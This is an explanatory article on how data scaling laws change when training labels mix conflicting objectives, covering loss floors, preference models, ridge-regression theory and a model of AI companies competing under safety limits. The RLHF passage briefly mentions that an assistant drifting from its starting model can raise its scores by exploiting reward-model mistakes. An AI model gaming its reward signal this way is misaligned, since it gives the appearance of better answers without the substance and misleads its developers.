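# Scaling laws when training labels mix several objectives or preferences

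## Data scaling laws and mixed labels: the background

A data scaling law is a formula for how a machine-learning model's error falls as its training set grows. Researchers have fitted such formulas to translation systems, image classifiers and especially large language models, and developers use them to judge how much more data is worth collecting. The usual formula rests on the rarely stated assumption that every label in the training set follows the same rule. Human labels often violate this assumption. Two annotators may prefer different answers from the same chatbot pair, or a company may have some examples labeled for helpfulness and others for safety when the two goals conflict. Collecting more data then also adds more conflicting labels.

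### The power law and its floor

A training example consists of an input and a label. For a model of house prices, the input is a description of the house and the label is its price. For a language model, the input is text and the label is the next token (a word or a piece of one). A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the label, for instance by squaring the difference between them. The test loss is the average loss over examples that were not used in training.

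Write N for the number of training examples. The law is then

loss = floor + A × N^(−ν)

where A is a constant and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the scaling exponent. The loss floor is whatever remains however much data of the same kind one adds. Subtracting it and taking logarithms gives log(loss − floor) = log A − ν log N, so the reducible part of the loss is a straight line on log-log axes, with slope −ν. An exponent of 1 means that twice the data halves the reducible loss. Exponents for language models are far smaller, and *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) spells out the cost: at 0.1, cutting the loss in half takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources.

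*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported power laws in training-set size for language modelling, translation, image classification and speech recognition. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text and found that the loss fell as N^(−0.095), where N is the number of tokens. Their formula has no floor, though they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the work that led to the Chinchilla model. They fitted the losses of more than 400 models with the formula 1.69 + 406.4/P^0.34 + 410.7/N^0.28, where P is the number of parameters. They interpret the 1.69 as the entropy of text, meaning the uncertainty about the next word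 that even a perfect predictor would still have.

A data exponent means little without the floor that goes with it, and differences in how the floor is treated may explain much of the gap between the two exponents, 0.095 and 0.28. Over the range of data that Kaplan and colleagues used, the Chinchilla formula for a very large model gives a loss that falls from about 5.3 to about 2.2. A straight line through those two totals on a log-log plot, with no floor subtracted, has an exponent of only 0.13. This calculation is only an illustration, because it extends the formula well below the 5 billion tokens at which its own data begin.

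Loss floors are hard to estimate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the Chinchilla data points from a published figure, refitted the same formula and got a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37. They traced the difference from the original fit to rounding and to an optimiser that had stopped too early. Better optimisation does not fully remove the uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built a synthetic example in which two curves both come within 1% of the best possible fit, yet differ 75-fold in the compute they imply for reaching a given loss at 300 times the training range. This ambiguity also makes it hard to tell whether disagreement among labellers has created a floor in the loss.

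Theorists also disagree about what sets the exponent. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measure how quickly correlations between tokens in a text fade with distance and how quickly extra context stops making the next token easier to predict, then calculate the exponent from these two properties. They predicted 0.185 for a corpus of machine-written short stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and the models they trained matched these predictions. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue instead that the exponent is near 1/3 in all current language models and that the data mainly affects the constant A. The two Chinchilla fits, 0.28 and 0.37, fall on either side of 1/3. The values from Cagnetta and colleagues are hard to reconcile with an exponent near 1/3, although their models had enough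 data to use only a few tens of tokens of context. A change in the data might therefore affect the floor, the constant or the exponent, and no settled theory rules out any of these.

### Mixed inputs, noisy labels, conflicting rules

"Mixed data" covers at least three situations. A labelling rule, or objective, is the function that turns an input into a label.

In the first situation, the inputs vary but the rule stays the same. Chinchilla's training text was 45% web pages, 30% books and 4% code, with the rest from news and other sources, and the task was always to predict the next token. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for choosing such proportions, and researchers have also fitted scaling laws to them. The proportions matter because the number of training tokens is limited, so more code leaves room for less news. But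 code does not contradict news, and the context nearly always shows which of the two the model is processing, so a large enough model trained on enough of both can learn both.

Labels can also contain random errors. Here there is one rule, and the labellers slip. If the slips average out to zero they cancel as labels accumulate, so they raise the constant A and slow the learning down, while the right answer stays within reach. (Slips that lean in one direction do not cancel, and behave more like a second rule.)

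The objectives conflict only when different labelling rules apply to the same kind of input. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, study a simple version in which all inputs come from one distribution. One linear rule, representing performance, labels a share α of the inputs, and a different linear rule, representing safety, labels the rest. The primary objective is the rule used to measure the loss, and α is the primary share. A model that returns one answer per input cannot satisfy both rules where they differ, and in this setting the exponent itself drops in stages as N grows. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (2024) examines a similar situation, with simulations that supplement a scarce dataset with cheaper data from a source whose underlying parameters differ.

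Real annotation projects tend to combine differences in the prompts annotators write, the mistakes they make and the values they hold. The label file does not separate these three sources of variation.

### Estimating one number

In the simplest case of conflicting labels, there are no inputs and the task is to estimate a single number from N labels. Each label has a 90% chance of coming from someone whose true answer is 1, which is the primary objective, and a 10% chance of coming from someone whose true answer is 0. Every label also has random noise with variance 1. Nobody records who gave which label, so the natural estimate is the average of all the labels. This is a small example of pooled training, which fits one model to everyone's labels without information about who gave them.

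The average settles on 0.9. Its expected squared distance from 1 has two parts. The squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and N does not appear in it. The variance is 1.09/N, where the 1 comes from the noise and the extra 0.09 = 0.9 × 0.1 from the luck of how many minority labels land in the sample. Together,

expected squared error = 1.09/N + 0.01

which is about 0.021 at N = 100 and 0.0101 at N = 10,000. A hundred times more data has halved the error, and from there even unlimited data would remove only another 1% of it. On log-log axes the total error runs down a slope close to −1 for the first few dozen labels, bends around N = 109, where the two parts are equal, and then goes flat. The reducible part keeps its exponent of 1 throughout.

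If the labels differed only by noise, centred on 1 with variance 1.09, the error would be 1.09/N with no floor. At N = 10,000, it would be roughly 90 times smaller than in the mixed case. The labels have the same spread in both cases but different averages.

With 100 labels from the majority alone, the expected error is 1/100 = 0.01, the same as with an unlimited number of mixed labels. If the dataset recorded who gave each label, a developer who cared only about the primary objective could remove the roughly 100 minority labels from a set of 1,000 and cut the error about tenfold.

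If the primary share is α and the two true answers differ by d, the floor is (1 − α)²d², so halving the minority's share reduces the floor to a quarter of its value.

### Which loss?

So far, error has been measured against the majority's answer. It could also be measured as the distance from the minority's answer, the average distance from each person's own answer, taken over the population, the loss for whichever group fares worst, or the error in predicting new labels from the same mixed pool. All of these are easy to compute in the one-number example.

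| Expected squared error of the plain average | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the primary objective (true answer 1) | 0.021 | 0.0101 | 0.01 |
| Against the minority's answer of 0, here also the worst-served group | 0.821 | 0.810 | 0.81 |
| Population average | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.09 |
| On held-out pooled labels | 1.101 | 1.090 | 1.09 |

The same extra data halves the first loss and takes about 1% off the second. The last row is what a developer would normally see, since held-out labels come from the same pool as the training labels. By that measure, training has gone very well, because the gap to the best achievable value has shrunk about a hundredfold, from 0.0109 to 0.0001. The measure doesn't show that one labeller in ten is getting an answer 0.9 away from their own. The average is also not the estimate one would choose to protect the worst-served group.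 An estimate of 0.5 would lower that group's loss to 0.25, but no quantity of pooled labels moves the average to 0.5.

More data can even increase the error for some people. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and moves as labels arrive, as though the data already included ten imaginary labels of 0. Going from 10 real labels to 1,000 then raises the expected error against the minority's answer from 0.23 to 0.80, while the expected error against the majority's answer falls from 0.33 to 0.013. Whether more data helps therefore depends on which loss is used.

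The choice of validation set matters even when no objectives conflict. A mixture tuned on one validation set may not transfer to another, which Chen and colleagues list as an open problem in data mixing.

### Preferences as labels

In chat assistant training, a label is usually an annotator's choice between two answers to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that such positions change, and the person preferred that answer. Developers collect comparisons because most people find comparing answers much easier than writing an ideal one.

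To learn from choices one needs a link between choices and quality. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With equal rewards the chance is 50%. A reward difference of 1 raises it to 73%, and a difference of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between rewards, not their absolute levels.

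A reward model scores responses. Developers often build one from a pretrained language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it so that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns high probability to the choices that annotators made. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which replaces the squared error used above.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the model it started from, because an assistant that drifts too far can raise its scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers.

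Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. When the trained model is the best solution to the penalised problem, the reward of an answer equals a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of giving that answer to the starting model's, plus terms that cancel when answers are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparisons.

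Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, but the standard Bradley–Terry model uses a single reward function for everybody. Suppose many people each compare A and B once, and nine in ten choose A. The model then fits a reward for A that is 2.2 higher than B's. The choices and the fit would be the same whether everyone mildly favoured A but had a one-in-ten chance of choosing B, or one person in ten firmly preferred B, so the data on that pair can't distinguish random slips from a real conflict of values.

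## Regression with two labelling rules: how the loss falls and where it stops

In the one-number example, a minority with a different answer put a floor under the loss, and the part above the floor kept falling as 1/N. A large model has more than one number to estimate. It learns finer detail as its training set grows, and conflicting labels can distort each new detail. Linear regression with a very large number of weights is about the simplest setting with this property. The loss still has a floor, but its fall slows long before it gets there. Jagadeesan and colleagues derived the scaling law for this setting as a step in a study of competition between AI companies. *Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025), the journal version of that work, states the same law and moves the derivation to an appendix.

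### One fit to two rules

An input x is a list of P numbers, and a linear rule β is a list of P weights. The label, written ⟨β, x⟩, is the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The primary objective, β1, again represents performance, and the second rule, β2, represents safety.

A developer labels a random share α of N inputs with β1 and the rest with β2. No label contains a random error, so every contradiction in the training set comes from the difference between the two rules. The developer then fits one list of weights to all N examples by ridge regression, which means choosing the β that minimises

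average of (label − ⟨β, x⟩)² over the N examples + λ‖β‖²

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the penalty on them. The loss is the average squared gap between the fitted answer and ⟨β1, x⟩ on new inputs.

With unlimited data and no penalty, the fitted weights are αβ1 + (1−α)β2, a weighted average of the two rules. This average differs from β1 by (1−α)(β2 − β1), so its loss is (1−α)²Δ, where Δ is the average squared difference between the two rules' labels for the same input. The one-number example had the same floor, with d² in place of Δ.

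### Strong and weak directions

How fast the loss approaches this floor depends on the inputs. They vary more in some directions than in others. Among descriptions of houses, a lot of the variation might lie along a direction that combines floor area with the number of rooms, and much less along one that reflects the age of the boiler. The eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix Σ are a set of uncorrelated directions of this kind, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. Numbering the directions from strongest to weakest, Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that

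- the variance of the inputs along direction i is i^(−1−γ), with γ > 0;
- the squared weight that each rule puts on direction i is i^(−δ) on average, with δ > 0;
- the product of the two rules' weights on direction i is ρ × i^(−δ) on average, with ρ at least 0 and below 1.

The averages are over random draws of the two rules. When γ is large, a few directions account for nearly all the variation in the inputs, and when δ is large, the rules depend mainly on the directions in which the inputs vary most. Either makes learning easier. The correlation ρ measures how closely the rules agree. At 0 their weights are unrelated, and as ρ approaches 1 they become the same rule. The scaling laws also assume the limit in which P, the number of weights, goes to infinity.

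These assumptions fix the scaling exponent for a training set with only one rule. Direction i contributes i^(−1−γ) × i^(−δ) to the variance of the primary labels. Suppose that N examples are enough to learn roughly the N strongest directions. The loss is then the sum of i^(−1−γ−δ) over all the weaker ones, and this sum is proportional to N^(−(δ+γ)). The full expression is

ν = min(2(1+γ), δ+γ)

The exponent is 2(1+γ) when the labelling rules put so little weight on weak directions that failing to learn them adds little to the loss. The rate at which the loss falls then depends on a small remaining error in the strongest directions. Since γ is positive, 2(1+γ) is more than 2, so any exponent as small as those of language models must be δ+γ.

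One reason for using this kind of regression is that it allows small exponents. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out in the journal version that regression with more weights than examples can have an exponent below 0.5, while classical regression, with fewer weights than examples, cannot.

### Replacing a random loss with a formula

Two training sets of the same size contain different inputs, so they give different losses. When N and P are both large, these differences mostly average out, and the loss is close to a fixed number that depends only on Σ, the two rules, α, λ and N. Random-matrix theorists call this number the deterministic equivalent of the loss. The ratio of the loss to its deterministic equivalent tends to 1 as N and P grow.

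The calculation rests on one substitution. Ridge regression works with the covariance of the N inputs in the sample, which is an imperfect estimate of Σ. Its effect is the same as using the true Σ with a larger penalty κ. If s_i is the variance along direction i, then κ is the solution of

λ/κ + (1/N) × sum over i of s_i/(s_i + κ) = 1

Each term of the sum is close to 1 when the variance along that direction is well above κ and close to 0 when it is well below. The sum therefore roughly counts the directions that the fit can resolve. With no penalty, the equation makes this count exactly N, which justifies the assumption above that N examples teach the model about N directions. A substantial penalty lowers the count, because κ is then about as large as λ and directions with variance below λ drop out. Writing m for the number of resolved directions,

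m ≈ min(λ^(−1/(1+γ)), N)

Choosing λ thus amounts to choosing m, with N as the maximum.

The complete formula for the loss has five terms and a correction factor. Three of the terms add up to the loss of a fit with unlimited data and penalty κ, and the other two correct for the finite sample. Jagadeesan and colleagues derive their scaling laws from this formula. Their theorems are therefore about a deterministic equivalent, which should track the actual loss closely at large N and P. They acknowledge that they don't bound the gap between the two, which a strict proof would require.

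### Three sources of error

With the power-law assumptions and a primary share of at least one half, the formula reduces to a sum of three errors (their Theorem 7). In terms of m it reads

loss ≈ m^(−ν) + (1−α)²(1−ρ) + (1−α)(1−ρ) × m/N

where ≈ allows for constant factors that depend on γ and δ but not on N, α, ρ or λ.

The first term, m^(−ν), is the finite-data error. It comes from the directions the fit has not resolved, and it would be the same if β1 had supplied every label.

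The loss floor is the mixture error, (1−α)²(1−ρ), which does not depend on N or λ. Its exact value follows from the assumptions, which make Δ equal to 2(1−ρ) times the variance of the primary labels. At α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the floor is 1% of that variance. A model that always outputs 0 has a loss equal to the variance, so pooled training can remove 99% of that loss.

The remaining term is the overfitting error, and it is the one that changes the exponent. Suppose that the two rules' labels for some input differ by u. The weighted average of the rules gives an answer in between. A primary label is (1−α)u away from this answer, and a label from β2 is αu away on the other side. Weighting the squares of these distances by how often each occurs gives

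α × (1−α)²u² + (1−α) × α²u² = α(1−α)u²

or α(1−α)Δ on average over inputs. The input gives no clue to which rule labelled it, so these deviations act like random noise, although neither rule contains any. In ordinary regression, estimating m weights from N noisy labels adds an error of about the noise variance times m/N. Here that is α(1−α)Δ × m/N, which matches the third term up to constants. The extra variance of 0.09/N in the one-number example was the same error with m stuck at 1, so it died away as fast as the rest of the variance. In high-dimensional regression a developer wants m to grow along with N, and then it lingers.

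### A penalty that shrinks too fast

If all labels follow one rule, there is no noise and no overfitting error, so it is best to resolve as many directions as possible. A developer can set the regularisation strength λ to practically zero without increasing the loss. Earlier work on single-rule regression established this.

With two rules and λ near zero, m equals N, so m/N is 1 at every training set size. The overfitting error stays at (1−α)(1−ρ) however much data is added, because the fit reproduces every training label, including those from β2. The same happens with any penalty that shrinks as fast as N^(−1−γ), because m then stays proportional to N. The limiting loss is 1/(1−α) times the floor set by the mixture error, or 10 times the floor when one label in ten comes from the second rule.

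That factor ignores constants, and here they matter. Setting λ = 0 in the full formula and letting N grow gives a limiting loss of

(1−α)²Δ + γα(1−α)Δ

which exceeds the floor by a factor of 1 + γα/(1−α). At α = 0.9 this is 1 + 9γ. It equals 10 if γ is 1, but only 2.8 if γ is 0.2. When γ is small, the fit spreads the noise over a great many weak directions, where it does less damage on new inputs. For an exponent typical of language models γ has to be small, because δ and γ must add up to ν. At ν = 0.34 the factor cannot be more than about 4.

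Too little regularisation raises the loss by a larger factor when the minority is smaller. With 1% of labels from β2, the factor 1/(1−α) is 100, although both the floor and the limiting loss are lower than with 10%.

### Balancing the errors

The best λ for a given N follows from the three errors. Let K = (1−α)(1−ρ), so that the overfitting error is K × m/N and the mixture error is (1−α)K. Resolving more directions lowers the finite-data error and raises the overfitting error. The mixture error doesn't depend on m. Up to constants, the sum is smallest when the two that do depend on it are equal:

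m^(−ν) = K × m/N, so m = (N/K)^(1/(1+ν))

Calculus gives the same answer with an extra factor of ν inside the bracket, which affects only the constant.

This balance is not always possible, because m can't exceed N. Setting m = N in the equation gives N = K^(−1/ν). With fewer examples than that, the finite-data error is larger than the overfitting error even when the fit resolves all N directions, so there is no reason to resolve fewer. The loss is then N^(−ν), as it would be with a single rule.

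Beyond K^(−1/ν) examples, the two errors balance and both equal (N/K)^(−ν/(1+ν)), so the exponent drops from ν to ν/(1+ν). The two rules and the inputs are the same as before. The exponent drops because the developer must now resolve fewer directions than there are examples, so each additional example helps less.

This slower decline continues until the two errors are down to the size of the mixture error. Setting (N/K)^(−ν/(1+ν)) equal to (1−α)K and solving for N gives (1−α)^(−(2+ν)/ν) × (1−ρ)^(−1/ν). From there on the exponent is 0, and more data can improve the loss by at most a constant factor. (The excess loss, which leaves out the floor, keeps falling.)

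The following results make up Corollary 8 of the 2024 version. Every entry for the loss and λ is up to constants.

| Rate of decline | Number of examples N | Loss | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for one rule: exponent ν | Up to K^(−1/ν) | N^(−ν) | N^(−(1+γ)) or anything smaller |
| Slowed: exponent ν/(1+ν) | From there to (1−α)^(−(2+ν)/ν) × (1−ρ)^(−1/ν) | (N/K)^(−ν/(1+ν)) | (K/N)^((1+γ)/(1+ν)) |
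| Plateau: exponent 0 | Beyond that | (1−α)²(1−ρ) | ((1−α)N)^(−(1+γ)) |

The penalties are easier to interpret as numbers of examples per resolved direction. While the loss falls at the single-rule rate, one example per direction is enough. During the slowed decline, the number rises steadily, reaching 1/(1−α) at the start of the plateau. On the plateau, any m works if it is large enough to push the finite-data error below the floor and no larger than (1−α)N. This range widens as N grows.

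Halving the loss takes 2^(1/ν) times as much data at the single-rule rate. During the slowed decline, it takes 2^(1+1/ν) times as much, which is twice the single-rule multiple for any ν.

### Why the second rule's labels do little harm at first

In small training sets, the loss falls as N^(−ν), where N counts all the labels, not just those from β1. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that the learner benefits from all of the data. This is because the fit loses the whole signal in a direction it fails to resolve, but much less in one it resolves from mixed labels. In a resolved direction, the weight settles on αβ1 + (1−α)β2. The error is then only 1% of the signal at α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, plus some noise from overfitting. A small training set leaves so many directions unresolved that errors in the resolved ones add little to the total loss. When ρ is above 0, a label from β2 also carries some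 information about β1.

The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than this, though. It requires α to be at least one half, so discarding every label from β2 would at most halve the training set. At ν = 0.34, halving the data raises N^(−ν) by 27%. At α = 0.9, the developer would lose a tenth of the data, and the loss would rise by less than 4%. Both changes are constant factors, which the theorem leaves out. It shows that the second rule's labels do not slow learning in a small training set, but whether they help depends on the constants.

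### An example with one label in ten from the second rule

Jagadeesan and colleagues use the values α = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and ν = 0.34 in their illustrations. With these values, K = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the mixture error is 0.005. The slowed decline begins at 0.05^(−1/0.34), or about 6,700 examples, where the loss is 0.05 and the exponent falls from 0.34 to 0.25. The plateau begins at about 59 million examples, where the loss is 0.005.

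| Training examples | Loss with mixed labels | Loss with primary labels only | Primary labels that match the mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 1,000 |
| 6,700 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 6,700 |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 0.014 | 0.0091 | 280,000 |
| 5.9 million | 0.0090 | 0.0050 | 1.05 million |
| 59 million | 0.0050 | 0.0023 | 5.9 million |
| 1 billion | 0.0050 | 0.0009 | 5.9 million |

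Primary labels alone reach 0.005 with 5.9 million examples, a tenth of what the mixture needs. This factor of ten is again 1/(1−α). Reducing the finite-data error to 0.005 requires resolving 5.9 million directions, whoever supplies the labels. Each direction needs one label with one rule but ten with two, because averaging over fewer would leave an overfitting error above the floor. Neither ν nor ρ affects the factor. For a target ℓ between 0.05 and 0.005, the mixture needs K/ℓ times as many labels as the primary objective alone, so the ratio rises gradually as the target falls. At a loss of 0.02 it is 2.5.

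If the dataset identifies the labels from β2, dropping them would barely change the loss with 6,700 examples. With 59 million examples, training on only the 53 million primary labels would give a loss of about 0.0024, half that of the mixture. With a billion examples, the loss would be less than a fifth of the mixture's.

All these numbers come from setting the hidden constants to 1 and counting only the largest error at each point, which is a rough approximation near the corners of the curve. At 59 million examples all three errors are about 0.005, and adding them up, with the best choice of m, gives a loss of about 0.014. Primary labels alone would reach 0.014 with some 300,000 examples, so by this calculation the mixture needs 200 times as much data rather than ten times. Both answers are compatible with the theorem, because it holds only up to constants and, at an exponent of 0.34, a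 factor of 3 in the loss corresponds to a factor of 25 in data. The dependence on α holds regardless of the constants. At the start of the plateau, reducing the minority from 10% of the labels to 1% multiplies the amount of data needed, relative to primary labels alone, by ten.

The minority's share has a much larger effect on when the slowdown starts. With 1% of labels from β2 and everything else unchanged, the loss falls at the single-rule rate up to 5.9 million examples and plateaus at 0.00005 after about 450 trillion. With an even split, the slowdown starts at about 60 examples, and the loss plateaus at 0.125 after about 900. A developer with a few million labels would almost certainly see the effect of an even split on a scaling plot, but probably not that of a 1% minority.

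### Whose exponent is 0.34?

Jagadeesan and colleagues take the value 0.34 from the Chinchilla work and describe it as an empirical scaling exponent for language models. This is the wrong exponent, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. The regression results are about the number of training examples, with the number of weights already infinite, so 0.28 would be the natural choice. The data exponent as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.37, is closer to the value in the illustrations.

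The theorems hold for any ν, so the mix-up affects only the numerical examples. Its effect on them is large, because 1/ν appears as a power in both boundaries. With α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5 as before:

| ν | Exponent during the slowed decline | Slowdown begins at | Plateau begins at | Primary labels alone reach 0.005 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (data, original fit) | 0.22 | 44,000 | 1.65 billion | 165 million |
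| 0.34 (model size) | 0.25 | 6,700 | 59 million | 5.9 million |
| 0.37 (data, refit) | 0.27 | 3,300 | 17 million | 1.7 million |

The two estimates of the data exponent come from the same experiments, but they imply starting points for the plateau that differ by a factor of 100.

The random-matrix assumptions that Jagadeesan and colleagues list in the journal version do not cover exponents this small, which are the values of ν that make the example resemble a language model. The assumptions require the expected sum of squared weights of β1, which is the sum of i^(−δ) over all directions, to stay bounded as P grows. When ν is below 1, δ must also be below 1, and the sum then grows without limit. The loss remains finite, so the formulas may well hold anyway.

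## Excess loss, competing developers and the limits of the regression model

When one label in ten comes from the second rule, the loss in the regression example stops improving at about 59 million examples. The fit keeps moving after that point, but toward the weighted average of the two rules, not β1. The excess loss (the loss minus the floor) measures this remaining progress.

The loss measures how well the model serves the primary objective. The excess loss is the part of that loss that a developer could remove by collecting more data of the same kind. When it is a small part of the total, more labels hardly help, and the developer has to change the mixture instead. When two developers have nearly equal floors, the one with the lower excess loss has the better model.

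### A third exponent

As before, m is the number of directions the fit resolves, and K = (1−α)(1−ρ). For a primary share of at least 0.75, Jagadeesan and colleagues show in their Theorem 9 that, up to constants,

excess loss ≈ m^(−ν) + K × m^(−ν′) + K × m/N, where ν′ = min(1+γ, δ+γ)

The first and last terms are the finite-data error and the overfitting error from the law for the loss. The middle term is new and replaces the floor.

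It comes from the penalty shrinking the fitted weights towards zero. Suppose the penalty shrinks the weight in some direction by a small fraction r. If all labels follow one rule, this is the only error in that direction, and it adds a term proportional to r² to the loss. With two rules, the weight already differs from β1 by (1−α)(β1 − β2), and shrinkage increases that gap on average, as long as most labels follow β1. Squaring the sum of the two errors produces a cross term proportional to r, which for small r is much larger than r². Slight shrinkage in the strongest directions therefore adds more to the loss than it would with a single rule.

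Whether the extra loss changes the exponent depends on δ, which measures how quickly the rules' weights fade in weaker directions. If δ is at most 1, then ν′ = ν, and the middle term is always smaller than the first because K is below 1. If δ is above 1, then ν′ is smaller than ν, and the middle term eventually overtakes the first. Corollary 10 of the paper gives the result with the best penalty at each N. The last two columns show this result for γ = 1, δ = 2.5, α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, which give ν = 3.5, ν′ = 2 and K = 0.05.

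| Number of examples N | Excess loss, up to constants | Range in the example | Exponent in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to K^(−1/ν) | N^(−ν) | Up to 2.4 | 3.5 |
| From there to K^(−(ν′+1)/(ν−ν′)) | (N/K)^(−ν/(1+ν)) | 2.4 to 400 | 0.78 |
| Beyond that, if δ is above 1 | K × N^(−ν′/(ν′+1)) | Above 400 | 0.67 |

In this example, the loss reaches its plateau at about 45 examples. Between 400 and 1 million examples, the excess loss falls from 0.0009 to 0.000005, while the total loss falls only from 0.0059 to 0.0050. At 1 million examples, the best fit resolves only about 100 directions, or one for about every 10,000 examples.

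The formula describes large training sets, so the change at two examples shouldn't be taken literally. The change at 400 would be hard to see in an experiment because 0.78 and 0.67 are so close.

The last row of the table requires δ > 1, which makes both 2(1+γ) and δ+γ, and therefore ν, greater than 1. That rules the row out at ν = 0.34, a typical exponent for language models. At that value, the excess loss falls with exponent 0.34 at first and 0.25 from then on, however much data the developer adds. Jagadeesan and colleagues note the condition on δ when they apply this law to competing companies, but then set ν = 0.34 and still describe three exponents. The journal version repeats this mistake, which affects their illustration but not the theorem.

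### How a safety limit lets a competitor in

Jagadeesan and colleagues used the laws to study whether a new AI company can compete with an established one. In their model, an incumbent has N_I inputs and an entrant has N_E. Each company chooses its own α and fits a ridge regression to the mixed labels. Users pick the model that performs better. A company suffers reputational damage if its safety violation exceeds a limit. The safety violation is the average squared gap between its model's answers and those of the safety rule β2. Jagadeesan and colleagues give the incumbent the stricter limit, arguing that some regulation is stricter for companies that train with a lot of computing power and that a large user base is more likely to uncover violations.

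The square roots of a linear model's performance loss and its safety violation add up to at least √Δ, where Δ is the average squared difference between the two rules' labels. With unlimited data, training on a mixture in which a share α of the labels follows the performance rule gives a safety violation of α²Δ and a performance loss of (1−α)²Δ. An incumbent whose safety violation is limited to 0.81Δ must therefore keep α at 0.9 or below, and its performance loss is at least 0.01Δ however much data it has.

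An entrant without a limit labels everything with β1, so its loss falls as N_E^(−ν) without levelling off. It can therefore overtake even an incumbent with unlimited data. The market-entry threshold is the smallest N_E at which the entrant performs at least as well as the incumbent.

At ν = 0.34, this threshold grows in proportion to N_I at first, then as N_I to the power 0.75, and finally stops growing. If the incumbent has α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, these changes occur at 6,700 and 59 million examples, as in the law for the loss, and the threshold never exceeds 5.9 million. While the incumbent is small, the entrant gains nothing from its freedom and needs about as much data as the incumbent has. The maximum threshold is very sensitive to the limit. Tightening the limit from 0.81Δ to 0.64Δ forces the incumbent down to α = 0.8 and lowers the maximum to about 100,000 examples. The threshold rises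 if the two rules agree more closely, because the incumbent gives up less performance to stay within its limit.

If the entrant also has a limit, it has its own floor. To overtake an incumbent with unlimited data, it must bring its excess loss, as given by the excess-loss law, below the gap between the two floors. The table sets the hidden constants to 1 and uses ν = 0.34, ρ = 0.5 and a limit of 0.81Δ for the incumbent.

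| Entrant's limit | Entrant's α | Gap between the floors | Examples the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.005 | 5.9 million |
| 0.90Δ | 0.95 | 0.0038 | 91 million |
| 0.83Δ | 0.91 | 0.00095 | 37 billion |
| 0.81Δ | 0.90 | 0 | No amount is enough |

Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude from these results that regulators face a trade-off. Closer scrutiny of dominant companies makes room for competitors, but the competitors enter the market by violating safety more, which may set off a race to the bottom. In the example, users who switch to the unconstrained entrant move from a model with a safety violation of 0.81Δ to one with a violation of Δ. Equal limits would prevent this, but would also remove the entrant's only advantage. Jagadeesan and colleagues don't settle how regulators should balance the two concerns. Competition may also weaken safety even when companies face the same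 limits. A working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn models firms racing to develop advanced AI, and according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the race may lead them to put speed first.

The model has a simple market in which all users want the same thing, companies don't compete on price, and nobody builds products on anyone else's AI model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) instead models a market where specialists adapt a general-purpose developer's technology and a minimum safety standard applies to the developer, the specialists, or both.

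### Which results depend on which assumptions

The exponent of 0.75 is less robust than the finite threshold. In the model, the incumbent writes its own labels and so knows which rule produced each one, but it still pools them at random, which creates the noise that slows its learning. It could instead label every input with the blend αβ1 + (1−α)β2. All its labels would then follow one rule, the overfitting error would disappear, and the loss would fall as N^(−ν) down to the same floor. (If a blended label cost as much as two ordinary ones, the company would have half as many, which changes only a constant.) The threshold would grow in proportion to N_I up to about 5.9 million and then stop, with no intermediate stage. Jagadeesan and colleagues justify the random mixture on the grounds that developers choose how to mix data from different sources and may have to split a limited annotation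 budget between objectives. The random mixture seems to me a better description of labels from annotators who disagree than of a company that has decided on a compromise.

Unlike real labels, the labels in the model also contain no random errors. The theorems don't cover labels with random errors, but the reasoning behind the overfitting error still applies. If random errors with variance σ² affect every label, the entrant has to average over noise too, even though it uses a single rule. Once both companies have slowed down, and until the incumbent reaches its plateau, the entrant needs about σ²/(σ² + K) times as much data as the incumbent. Because this fraction is fixed, the exponent goes back from 0.75 to 1. If σ² equals K, the fraction is a half, and the entrant needs about 59 million examples, instead of 5.9 million, to overtake an incumbent with unlimited data.

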